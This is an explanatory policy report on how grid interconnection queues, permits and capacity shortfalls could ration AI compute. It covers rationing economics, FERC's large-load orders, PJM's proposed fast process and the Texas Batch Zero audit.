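# Compute scarcity as a political constraint: how grid queues, permits and public opposition could ration AI capacity

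## What AI compute is, and how a scarce good gets shared out

AI compute is the computing power that companies use to train artificial intelligence models, run research experiments and serve users. It comes from specialised chips, installed by the tens of thousands in data centres, the largest of which draw as much electricity as a city. A data centre needs land, permits and a connection to the power grid, so the supply of compute depends on planning boards and utilities as well as chip factories. Economists have long studied the rules that determine who goes without when a good is scarce.

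### From a plot of land to an answered question

A developer with a site must apply for several kinds of approval. *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists six main types of permit, covering land use and the environment at federal, state and local level. The data centre, any power plant that feeds it and the transmission lines between them need separate permits. A new line also needs approval from state utility commissions, and US lines since 2005 have taken more than ten years on average to complete. The local utility must also agree to connect the site to the grid, and developers have to queue for a connection. They generally need every approval except the grid connection before they can start to build.

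The developer then builds a substation to take in the power, puts up the building with its cooling equipment, lays fibre-optic cable and, usually last, installs the servers that hold the chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates that a major US project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips and a German one 42, not counting the early work on land and planning permission. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, powered up the first 147 megawatts (MW) of its site at Abilene, Texas, in thirteen months. Once the chips are running, a user's question travels through the cable to a server that holds a trained model, and the chips compute an answer and send it back.

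Most of the cost of building an AI data centre is computing hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and permit filings, puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt (GW) of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that and everything else, including land, for $14 billion, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A separate Epoch AI model of a 1 GW site spreads the cost of hardware and buildings over their working lives and puts the total cost at $8.5 billion a year. The model assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, that chips run at 71% of capacity, and that cooling and other overheads add 14% to power use. This implies an electricity bill of roughly $590 million a year, about 7% of the total. A builder can therefore tolerate high electricity prices far more easily than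 a lack of electricity.

As of November 2026, the largest AI data centre is the Amazon and Anthropic site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second at 946 MW, and Abilene is third at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. About a fifth of Epoch's estimates miss the true value by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain. All the world's AI chips together draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, around 2% of US GDP.

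Companies use this capacity for training, experiments and inference. In training, chips process vast amounts of data for weeks or months, adjusting the model until it reproduces the patterns in the data. Experiments are runs in which researchers try out ideas. Inference is running a trained model to answer users or carry out tasks. Training and experiments, together called research compute, compete with inference for the same chips. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim cited reports that about 60% of compute went to research and development. He explained that serving users takes up so much of the rest because a provider needs close to a hundred times the compute if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily.

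Frontier training has needed enormous power at a single site, whereas inference works well from many smaller sites near users. A county that rejects one giant campus may therefore hurt training considerably but barely affect inference. In 2025 Anthropic expected to use a 5 GW data centre for a single training run in 2028. The largest site on Epoch's list of projects under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW in 2028. Either Anthropic's forecast was too high or the largest runs will have to use several sites.

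### Scarcity, rationing and political limits

Compute is scarce when buyers want more of it at the current price than sellers can supply. Scarcity doesn't always lead to rationing. Parish (1981), in *Economic Analysis of Non-Price Rationing with Particular Reference to Petrol*, a paper for the Australian government, gives the example of potatoes and onions. They often run short, but greengrocers routinely change their prices, and shoppers willing to pay can still get some. Rationing begins when the price doesn't bring demand into line with supply, and some other rule has to determine who gets the good.

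In parts of the compute market, as in the potato market, a shortage pushes up prices. Rents for Nvidia's H200 chips rose 160% between January and October 2026, and rents for the older H100 rose 35%, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. But the shortage is not uniform. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, published around the start of December, brokers described AI start-ups that had rented more servers than they needed.

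Compute is scarce partly because of physical limits. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers still asked for more. Heim adds memory chips, which only a handful of companies can make, and gas turbines, whose makers had seen a decade of flat demand. Anthropic's paper lists electricians and transformers. Money is also a limit, though so far a looser one. In August 2026 Epoch AI judged from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, although in June it had found that capital spending at five big technology companies was about to exceed the cash from their operations.

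In this report, a limit is political if a public authority could lift it by changing a decision or a rule, without anyone having to manufacture anything. Examples include a zoning refusal, a moratorium, a state commission's decision on a power line, and the rule that sets the order of a queue. The wait for a grid connection is only partly political, because it results from both procedure and a shortage of transformers. A political limit reduces total AI compute only when it is the tightest limit. If chips run out first, refusing a permit changes where the chips go but not how many there are.

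Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate what such limits cost. In their financial model of a 100 MW US data centre, each year of delay costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the site's value over its life, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. They call the results tentative because most of the real figures are company secrets, but the comparison helps explain why builders will pay so much to avoid a wait.

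### Five ways of sharing

A price gives the good to whoever pays most, as when cloud companies rent out chips at the market rate. A queue gives it to whoever came first, which is how many utilities have handled requests for grid connections. A quota or permit fixes how much a party may have. For example, Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A priority list ranks users by type. Anthropic's 2025 paper proposed one, suggesting that the US government could require grid connections for projects critical to national security. In a merit contest, judges choose among applicants, as in the European Commission's AI Gigafactories programme. The programme had drawn 76 expressions of interest by June 2025, but construction had not started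 a year later.

Every way of sharing out a scarce good, except by price, requires somebody who can count the good and withhold it. *Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence* argues that compute is unusually well suited to this because authorities can detect it, measure it and exclude people from it, and because very few companies produce the chips. Exclusion is still imperfect. US export controls bar Nvidia's best chips from China, but a rack of them that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold there for $2.8 million in October 2026.

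Real systems mix the rules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend a fast track for data centres that bring clean energy, invest in the grid or commit to paying certain taxes, which amounts to adding a paid lane to a queue. Corvalan (2025), in *The Distributional Consequences of Paid-Priority Queues*, models what happens when a service adds such a lane to a single free queue. In the model, the wait in the free lane gets longer, and the rich gain while the poor lose, regardless of how much either group values the service. People in the middle pay for the fast lane although they would have preferred the single queue, so heavy use of a fast lane doesn't prove that applicants like the arrangement. The model holds the number of places fixed, so it doesn't cover a fast lane whose fees pay for new power lines, which could leave everyone better off.

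### What it costs to hold the price down

Suppose 100 units of compute are available, and at a price *p* buyers want 200 − 10*p* units. At a price of 10, they want exactly 100 and the market clears. If a regulator or the seller holds the price at 6, buyers want 140 units, and 40 units of that demand go unmet.

If the rule is first come, first served, people turn up early. The buyer of the hundredth unit values it at 10 and pays only 6, so that buyer will tolerate a wait equivalent to paying up to 4 more. Anyone hoping to wait less finds the line already full, so everyone served loses the equivalent of 4 per unit, or 400 over 100 units. At a price of 10, the seller would have received that 400 as money, but no one receives what buyers lose by waiting.

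A lottery among the 140 requests avoids the waiting but gives some units to people who barely want them. Parish shows that, with a straight-line demand curve, the lottery wastes exactly half as much as the queue.

| Rule | Buyers' gain | Seller's revenue | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 10 | 500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Price of 6, queue | 500 | 600 | 400 |
| Price of 6, lottery | 700 | 600 | 200 |

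Buyers' gain is the value of the units to those who get them, minus the money they pay and the value they lose by waiting. The low price with a queue leaves buyers as a group no better off, since they gain 500 either way, and it leaves the seller 400 worse off.

The lottery's advantage over the queue depends on the shape of demand. When a few buyers value the good enormously and the rest only moderately, the demand curve bends, and a lottery does badly because those few may not win. For one common curve of this kind, with a demand elasticity of −2, Parish finds that the lottery wastes twice as much as the queue. Compute probably fits this case better, because a frontier developer can do much more with an extra cluster than most other buyers can.

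There is a further loss when the good can go to more than one place. Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls*, note that a seller who earns the same price everywhere has no reason to favour the place with the greatest shortage. The place that is cheapest to deliver to fills up first, even if the difference is only a cent, and the most expensive may get nothing. If the example is split into two identical regions, each wanting 70 units at a price of 6, one gets its 70 and the other gets 30. The last unit is then worth 6 in the first region and 14 in the second, and an even split would have been worth 80 more in total. For the US petrol shortage of 1973–74, Albrecht and colleagues estimate this kind of loss at roughly one to nine times the loss from the reduced quantity itself.

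No law caps the price of compute, so the 6 in the example would come mostly from earlier in the supply chain. Authorities do not auction zoning approvals, and a utility does not ordinarily sell the next place in its queue to the highest bidder. Compute itself can then sell at whatever price the market will bear, and the owner of a site that already has power keeps the difference.

Some sellers also choose to ration. Heim observes that AI companies have preferred usage caps to higher prices. Older work on other industries suggests why that can be good business. *The Theory of Allocation and Its Implications for Marketing and Industrial Structure* (1991) reports that suppliers in several trades turn away new customers and put established ones on quotas, and argues that this is efficient. Gilbert and Klemperer's *An Equilibrium Theory of Rationing* (1993) considers customers who must spend their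 own money before they can use a product. These customers want some assurance that the seller will not take all the gain later, and a steady price with occasional shortages can provide it. A software firm that builds its product around one company's model is in a similar position.

### Barzel: waiting as a price

The idea that a queue clears a market much as a price does goes back to Barzel's *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (1974). *Queuing Lines and Lists*, a set of Clemson University teaching notes, sets out the argument. If a supplier gives away a fixed stock of a good, the market-clearing price would have been *P*, and everyone values an hour at the wage *w*, the line forms *P*/*w* hours before the doors open. With a price of $40 and a wage of $20 an hour, people wait two hours. Anyone who came later would find the stock gone, and coming earlier would waste time.

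Faster service does not shorten the wait, because the wait depends on what the good is worth to the last person served. Making the wait more pleasant does not help either. In the model in University of Wisconsin's *Queuing Markets*, people wait twice as long if each hour in line is half as burdensome. If all the buyers are alike, the burden of waiting cancels out the entire value of the good. Queues also do not always favour the poor, since the rich will fill the line for any good whose demand rises faster with income than it falls with price.

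Firms that want a grid connection join a list and get on with other work, so they lose only what the delay takes from the project's value. The Clemson notes also cover this case, using a model by Lindsay and Feigenbaum. Something worth *V* today is worth *V*e^(−*gt*) after a wait of *t* years, where *g* is the rate at which delay reduces its value, and an applicant joins the list if the remaining value exceeds the cost *c* of joining. At the 5.5% a year that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate, a $10 billion data centre that waits five years loses roughly a quarter of its value. It is still worth about $7.5 billion, so no ordinary application fee would deter its owner. A company racing its rivals to the next model probably loses more than 5.5% a year, but waiting still deters very few projects, and the list grows long.

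This makes a grid queue worse at sorting than Barzel's line. In Barzel's model, when everyone's time is worth the same, the buyers who most want the good arrive early enough to get it. On a list, the date of an application reveals little about its worth, so the outcome becomes more like a lottery with a wait. Applicants may also spend money to be early. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* applies Barzel's reasoning to more than 73,000 homestead claims and finds that settlers raced faster where the land was better or racing was cheaper. A developer who files for a connection before finding a tenant is racing in a similar way.

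Two more of the model's assumptions are doubtful for compute. It assumes that nobody resells, but companies do rent out spare servers, which moves capacity back towards the highest bidder while leaving the profit with whoever got it first. It also assumes that supply is fixed, which is roughly true of chips for a year or two, until high prices have paid for new factories. This is truer of permits, because a high price for compute gives a planning board no particular reason to approve more sites, so Barzel's assumption fits a political limit better than a physical one.

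### Weitzman: equal shares against prices

Three years after Barzel wrote about waste, Weitzman took up one narrow form of fairness in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*. He compared a market price with an equal ration for everyone to see which comes closer to giving people what they need.

In Weitzman's model, a buyer demands *A* − *B*λ*p* + ε units at price *p*. Here ε measures the buyer's need and averages zero. λ measures how much an extra dollar matters to the buyer; it averages one and is higher for the poor. Weitzman's ideal is what people would buy if all had the same income, and he scores each rule by its average squared distance from that ideal, so a lower score is better. Equal rations score Var(ε), because they don't adjust for need. Prices score *B*²*p*²Var(λ), with *p* at the market-clearing level, because purchases also depend on income.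 Greater variation in need therefore favors prices, and greater variation in income favors equal rations.

In the market from the earlier example, either prices or equal rations can work better, depending on the income gap. Twenty buyers share the 100 units. Half need 2 units more than the average of 5, and half need 2 fewer. Half are rich (λ = 0.5) and half are poor (λ = 1.5), with no link between wealth and need. At the market price of 10, a rich buyer with little need takes 5.5 units and a poor buyer with great need takes 4.5, where the ideal would be 3 and 7. Prices score 6.25 and equal rations score 4, so rations work better, since a lower score is better. If the income gap narrows to λ = 0.8 and 1.2, the score for prices drops to 1 and prices work better.

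Weitzman had in mind goods such as basic food, medical care and legal aid, whose distribution a society cares about for its own sake. Few people feel that way about a software company's supply of chips. The company's demand reflects the profit it hopes to make, and needs in this sense vary so much between a frontier developer and a small firm with a chatbot that prices would work better than rations under his formula anyway. The case for rations is stronger for users with a good purpose and little money, such as university laboratories and public hospitals. A dollar matters far more to them than to a company that can easily raise money from investors, and they may be priced out of the market whatever the merit of their work.

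The assumption that need and income are unrelated is also doubtful. Investors give the most money to the companies with the most use for chips, so it is hard to tell from purchases alone how much of the demand comes from need and how much from wealth.

Equal sharing also requires a good that can be divided. Parish gives the hernia operation as an example of one that can't, since nobody can have three-quarters of an operation. Inference is easy to divide, and a provider can give every subscriber the same weekly allowance. A large training run is closer to the operation. If a hundred laboratories each got an equal share of a cluster that could train one frontier model, none of them could train one with its share.

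## The queue for a grid connection

In much of the United States, a data centre needs the agreement of both the local utility and a regional grid operator before it can draw power. The operator runs the high-voltage network for many utilities and must judge whether it can carry the extra load. PJM, the largest of these operators, covers 13 states and Washington, D.C., and ERCOT runs the grid that carries about 90% of Texas's electricity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power. It oversees PJM and five other operators but largely leaves ERCOT to the state of Texas.

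### From request to energization

The Texas procedure for sites of 75 MW or more follows the usual steps. A developer files a request through the local utility, with computer models of the site's electrical behaviour and a plan for switching it on. The developer also posts a deposit, which POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) puts at $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW campus. ERCOT asks a sample of applicants for evidence that the project is real, such as equipment orders, land agreements and contracts with the companies that will use the building.

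Engineers next study the request by adding the new site to a model of the grid and simulating the hours of highest demand, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). If a line or transformer would overload, they work out which upgrade would prevent it and estimate the cost. The developer uses the estimate to decide whether to go on. A second study determines how to wire the site to the grid and produces another estimate, after which the developer can still drop out.

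A developer who stays in the queue signs an interconnection agreement, and the utility starts on the upgrades, which can take years. The last step is energization, when the site is allowed to begin drawing power. In Texas, this requires a separate approval from ERCOT after a grid stability check, so a site can still be without power after its building and substation are finished.

### Two queues with different waits

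Power plants wait in a separate queue. The median US plant waited less than 20 months for its connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress. For agreements signed in 2023, the paperwork and studies alone took a median of 34 months. ENR's *Grid Operator PJM Interconnection Aims Changes to Speed New Capacity Adds* reports that PJM stopped taking new plant applications for four years while it cleared its backlog. When it reopened, 811 projects applied by the April 2026 deadline, and 715 remained after PJM's checks, according to T&D World's *PJM Fast Tracks 700 Energy Projects into First Reformed Grid Review*. A June order from FERC (2026) also lets PJM study up to ten large plants a year outside the normal cycle.

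Figures for data centres are less complete. *Large Load Reform*, by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the wait at up to seven years in some regions as of mid-2026. That is a worst case, and a national median would be hard to work out. Federal reforms in 2023 addressed the queue for power plants, but the think tank IFP describes connections for power users as a patchwork of inconsistent utility practices. In PJM, the study stage takes about two years, before any construction. In Texas, the current study will allocate capacity for 2028 at the earliest, and ERCOT expects to open applications for the next round in summer 2027.

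The queues for data centres and power plants affect each other. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and data centres account for 30 GW of that. A data centre can reach the front of its queue while the plants meant to supply it are still waiting to connect.

### Why the list fills with projects nobody will build

If filing is nearly free and the earliest request goes first, a developer has reason to file early and in several places. The solar trade association SEIA (2025) told FERC that data centres often submit multiple requests for the same project. These extra requests make the wait longer and less predictable, which gives developers more reason to file before they have a customer. In Texas, data centre requests roughly tripled in nine months, from 143.5 GW in October 2025 to about 90% of a 474 GW queue in July 2026. The record peak demand for the entire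 Texas grid is 91 GW. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

Phantom requests do harm even if nobody builds the projects. Suppose a line has 500 MW to spare, and developers request 300 MW each for projects A, B and C, in that order. A fits but B doesn't, so B's study includes a new line that costs $90 million and adds 600 MW of capacity. Engineers then study C on the assumption that B's line will exist, so C pays nothing. If B drops out, C no longer fits, the engineers have to start again, and C has to pay the $90 million. In a real case involving a power plant, a restudy raised the upgrade bill of a 242 MW wind project from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project was already running.

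A batch study puts A, B and C into one simulation. They share the new line at $30 million each, and if B leaves, A and C pay $45 million each. Their bills can still change, but far less, and no longer depend on who filed an hour earlier. They have to meet the batch's deadline instead.

Deposits work on a different group of applicants. Alone, they deter speculators much better than rich companies that file in many places. A landowner with a 100 MW request and no tenant might think that a place in the queue would add $20 million to the value of the plot if a tenant turned up. If filing is free, any chance of a tenant makes it worthwhile. If dropping out costs the full Texas deposit of $5 million, the chance must be at least one in five. The same deposit is trivial for a large technology company. In the Carnegie Endowment model described earlier, a year's delay costs a 100 MW site $550 million,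 so a duplicate request that costs $5 million pays for itself if it saves four days. Texas law also makes applicants disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, but a company can still file in Texas and Ohio at once.

Readiness tests require things that a pure speculator lacks. PJM's rules for power plants, as summarised by JD Supra, require control of the whole site for at least a year and a first readiness deposit of $4,000 per megawatt. PJM calls this "first-ready, first-served". Such tests favour developers who can buy land and sign customers before they know whether they'll get power, and those developers are usually large.

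Minimum-payment tariffs discourage companies from requesting more power than they need by billing them for some power whether or not they use it. A company that expects to need 400 MW but requests 1,000 MW to be safe would pay for 800 MW every month if its contract set the minimum at 80% of its request. Staff at the Texas commission proposed a standard contract along these lines in November 2026. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, it would set a minimum billing demand based on the contracted peak, make the customer pay the full cost of its connection facilities, and let ERCOT reallocate the customer's capacity in some circumstances. Comments are due on 14 December.

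Works in Progress goes further and proposes auctioning places in a fast lane. It argues that officials who score applications can't know what developers know, such as whether neighbours oppose the project or a rare bird nests on the site, and that developers' bids would reflect this knowledge. An auction would also raise money for wires, unlike a queue. But bids also reflect access to capital, the same weakness that prices have in Weitzman's model. No US operator has adopted the idea for data centres.

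### FERC's six orders and the replies

In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC to consider taking charge of grid connections for users above 20 MW. He also suggested standardizing studies nationwide and making large users pay for all the network upgrades they cause. Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators* reports that the commissioners unanimously declined to assert federal jurisdiction over the connection process. On 18 June 2026 they instead ordered each of the six grid operators they regulate to defend its rules or propose new ones.

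FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), in the version addressed to PJM, finds that PJM's tariff "appears to be unjust, unreasonable, or unduly discriminatory or preferential". It suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer of 50 MW or more at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. The order leaves existing agreements unchanged and asks for time to finish contracts close to signature, which helps customers who started early.

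All six orders raise the same five problems:

- Large users lack a clear and quick process for applications and studies.
- Other customers may end up paying for upgrades that a data centre made necessary, and the costs are hard to see.
- The rules are unclear for data centres that share a site with a power plant or generate their own power.
- Users willing to cut their consumption on request have too few services designed for them.
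- Operators need a process for studying power plants that serve a data centre next door or nearby.

Majkut and colleagues checked the six operators' existing rules against these five points and found only 6 of the 30 pairings of operator and point plausibly good enough. The operators did worst on protecting other customers from costs. Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers much of the Great Plains, came closest to passing.

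The orders set a 60-day deadline, but the proposals arrived in November. *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a review by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that the proposals use similar tools but do not form a national system.

| Operator | Region | Main features of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest | Joint study of data centres and power plants in 12 months; three new services |
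| SPP | Great Plains | Keeps its existing large-load study; limits how much of an upgrade other customers fund |
| MISO | Midwest and part of the South | Standard cost-recovery contracts, financial security and a public dashboard |
| NYISO | New York | New procedures with firm, non-firm and zero-withdrawal service |
| CAISO | Most of California | Local utilities stay in the lead; an interim flexible connection |
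| ISO-NE | New England | Customers who want firm service must bring new power supply; exit fees |

Firm service means the site may draw its full amount of power at any hour, barring an emergency. Non-firm service lets the operator reduce the site's draw when the grid is short of capacity, which is called curtailment.

Customers across the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) region would fund upgrades for a new connection up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. Above 50 MW, the $25 million limit applies, so a 1 GW campus would get only $25,000 per megawatt and would pay the rest of the upgrade cost itself over as long as 40 years.

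SPP also offers a non-firm service that needs no upgrades, but the customer has to stop drawing power whenever the local price passes $25 per megawatt-hour. That is less than a third of the electricity price in Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW site. An owner with $30 billion of computing hardware would be unlikely to leave it idle at such an ordinary price. SPP's other non-firm option, a temporary service for up to seven years while the customer waits for full service, looks more useful for AI.

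FERC has authority only at the wholesale level. It can make a grid operator publish what a data centre's upgrades cost, but state commissions decide how much of that cost is added to household bills.

### PJM's Fast Energization Process

PJM filed the most sweeping of the six replies on 16 November. Its current process for power plants includes three complete impact studies, and it handles data centres through separate procedures. Its proposed process would study both together in a single 12-month cycle.

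According to The Vanguard USA (2026), a cycle would open with a screening window in which PJM runs its impact analysis twice. Developers would get an early idea of the upgrades they face, then decide whether to commit money and prove they are ready. PJM would run one full study on the projects that remain. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) explains that the readiness tests would be stricter and come earlier, so that doubtful projects leave before they can distort other projects' results.

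PJM would also keep a registry of every site of 50 MW or more. Each existing site would get a baseline for the service it already has, and PJM would study any increase above that baseline. This would prevent data centres from growing without joining the queue and protect the capacity that existing sites already hold.

The three new services are for customers who can accept less than a fully guaranteed supply. Interim Network Integration Transmission Service would let a site draw power while its upgrades are under construction, provided it cuts back when told. Firm Contract Demand would guarantee a fixed amount of grid power, and the customer would have to cover anything above that with its own generation or go without. Non-Firm Contract Demand would supply power only when the network has room. Customers must show that they can cut their use within five minutes of being told to. A first failure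 brings a 120-day suspension, and a second ends the service.

PJM has asked FERC to rule within 120 days and wants the new services to take effect on 16 March 2027. The joint study will start later, because the current cycle of power plants must be far enough along first. PJM expects the first application window to open in late November 2027. A data centre that applies then would get its results around the end of 2028 if everything ran on schedule, and construction of any upgrades would follow.

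The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told PJM's board in October that a combined process could complicate connections and lengthen delays, as The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* reports. The worry is reasonable, because a joint study has more participants who can drop out and change the results for the rest, and PJM recently needed four years to clear a backlog that contained only power plants. On the other hand, separate studies can fail to show that a new plant beside a new data centre needs less transmission than either would alone. Whether PJM can keep to 12 months probably depends on how many doubtful projects the screening window removes.

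### Texas: Batch Zero and the governor's audit

ERCOT had been reviewing large requests one at a time and repeating studies whenever a new project changed the assumptions behind an earlier one. On 18 June 2026, the day of FERC's orders, the Texas commission approved a batch process to replace these individual reviews. The first batch, Batch Zero, would determine how many megawatts each qualified project could have in each year from 2028 to 2032, and which upgrades it would have to help pay for. The process also included a path for customers who agree to curtailment when local lines are full (ERCOT, 2026).

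On 3 August, soon after Batch Zero began, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue and said that any project that failed to comply must be denied a connection. In his letter, he cited the size of the queue and the failure of some data centres to answer an earlier state survey on water and power. ERCOT stopped classifying projects the same day and also stopped approving energization for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more.

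Besides electricity, the audit covers subjects including tax breaks, water, cooling, noise, lighting, traffic and ownership, according to Mondaq's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement For Data Center Projects* (2026). ERCOT first expected the audit to cover 250 to 300 projects, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). The number later passed 400, after ERCOT extended the review of community effects to sites as small as 25 MW.

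In September, during the audit, ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects totaling 66.4 GW in a top tier called base load, and 158 projects totaling 127.9 GW in a second tier called studied load. It excluded 373 projects with 302.2 GW, about three-fifths of the total power. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) warns that projects can still lose their place if they fail verification or don't correct their technical models. Excluded developers can take the decision to dispute resolution or wait for a later batch.

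Deposits and readiness checks removed a large part of the list, yet the two surviving tiers add up to 194 GW, more than twice Texas's record demand. If every surviving project posted the full $50,000 per megawatt, developers have put up nearly $10 billion to stay in the queue. Either many of them intend to build, or a place in the queue is worth so much that the deposit is too small to deter speculation.

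The timetable has slipped repeatedly. Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed Batch Zero Process* describes an early plan to deliver study results by 29 January 2027. The approved version moved the date to 9 April. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) reports that in August ERCOT's general counsel, Chad Seely, told the commission that the study would miss that date too and that there was no new one yet.

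The audit most affects projects that were almost finished. In August, 17 large loads, mostly data centres, had passed every ERCOT check except the approval to energize and were expected to start up before the end of the year. Their combined peak demand would reach about 6.6 GW over five years, more than six times the size of the largest AI data centre now running. By the commission's meeting on 17 December, the hold will have lasted four and a half months. Using the Carnegie model's cost of delay, a 100 MW site that was otherwise ready would have lost about $200 million by then, forty times its deposit.

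In mid-November Texas ended one of its two pauses on data centres, Abbott's September order that the state's environmental agency stop issuing them permits. As of 28 November there was no public sign that the other pause, on grid connections, had ended, so news reports that month that Texas had lifted its freeze were only half right. On 3 December ERCOT said that 95% of the projects had answered its survey of more than 250 questions, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Only six had agreed to make their answers public. ERCOT plans to finish by 10 December and present its findings on the 17th. Even if it finds no problems, data centres may still face restrictions, since Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has pledged a moratorium on them and legislators have already filed bills to restrict them.

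### What gets a project connected

Nearly every step requires money. The Texas deposit is only about 0.1% of a data centre's capital cost, but charges of that size can still keep out a small developer with a plausible plan and weak credit.

Filing early still helps, but now less for the place in line than for the protection each reform gives to those who acted before it. FERC respects existing deals, and early movers also benefit from PJM's baselines and the top tier in Texas. The 17 stranded Texas projects show that this protection can fail at the last step.

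A developer who supplies its own generation can sometimes avoid the problem. New England would require new supply from anyone who wants firm service, and in Texas a site with no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's process. The day after Abbott's letter, Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers who need power quickly to consider starting operations without connecting to ERCOT's grid.

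Agreeing to occasional shutdowns in exchange for an earlier connection may be the best deal for a data centre owner. In Epoch AI's model, a 1 GW site costs roughly $1 million an hour to own and run, so shutting down for 100 hours a year would lose the owner about $100 million. Connecting a year sooner would be worth about $5.5 billion at the Carnegie rate for delay. Training suits this arrangement better than inference because a training run can be saved and resumed later, while inference users expect immediate answers. Until 2026, few grid operators offered this kind of service, so most data centres couldn't have made the trade.

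A university cluster or a modest inference site may never enter these queues, because FERC's suggested definition starts at 50 MW and the Texas process at 75 MW. Texas utilities list 157 data centres and cryptocurrency mines below the 75 MW threshold, with an average size of 56 MW. The largest training sites are too big to avoid the queues this way. The purpose of the computing has little effect on a project's place in the queue, and none of the six proposals, as Holland & Knight describe them, would put a hospital's data centre ahead of a chatbot company's.

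### How much of the wait is political

Changing the rules would eliminate parts of the wait. The clearest example is in the Texas audit, where the 17 finished projects need a signature but no new equipment. Studies also take as long as they do mostly because of procedure, as PJM implicitly concedes by proposing to halve their length. FERC also chose to leave the process to regions and states, although a single national rule might have delayed the operators that were already ahead.

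Upgrades are harder to eliminate, because transformers have to be made and lines have to be built. But the number of upgrades a site needs depends on a rule. Engineers normally test whether the grid could serve the site at full power in the worst hour of the year, though most of the network has spare capacity the rest of the time. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused for half the time. A grid operator that accepts a site's promise to switch off in the worst hours can connect it to existing wires.

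Flexibility helps the first few gigawatts most, because each flexible site uses up some of the spare hours and the next one has to switch off more often. Eventually it becomes better to wait for new lines and power plants. In late 2026, the limit on the 6.6 GW held at the last step in Texas is political, but most of the projects in the 194 GW behind it would have to wait for equipment that hasn't been built, even if the governor cancelled the audit.

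## Who is cut off first when power runs short

A grid connection gives a data centre the wires it needs, but the region may still have too few power plants to meet demand in the hottest and coldest hours of the year. Grid operators prepare for those hours by paying plant owners in advance to be available. If that fails, some customers have to lose power, and through most of 2026 the grid operator PJM tried to make new data centres the first to be cut off.

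### How PJM buys capacity

PJM holds a capacity auction for each delivery year, which runs from June to May. It forecasts the year's peak demand and adds a reserve margin for breakdowns and extreme weather. Power plant owners offer capacity at a price, and so do customers who promise to cut their use when asked (demand response). PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted supplier the same price. This payment is only for being available, and plants sell their electricity separately. The companies that supply homes and businesses cover the cost and pass it on in bills.

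The price rose more than elevenfold in five auctions, according to The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (2026).

| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Shortfall against PJM's target |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | None |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | None |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | None |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | About 6.6 GW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | 6,831 MW |

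PJM missed its capacity target for the first time in December 2025, in the auction for 2027/28, and missed it again in July 2026. For every 100 MW of expected peak demand in 2028/29, PJM wanted about 120 MW of capacity and got about 114 MW. That is enough for an ordinary hot day, but perhaps not for a severe heatwave in which several large plants break down.

The cap kept the July price well below the market-clearing level. *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in PJM's simulation without a cap, the price would have been $554.72 and the total cost would have been $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion. As in the example of the price held at 6, something other than price then has to determine who goes without power.

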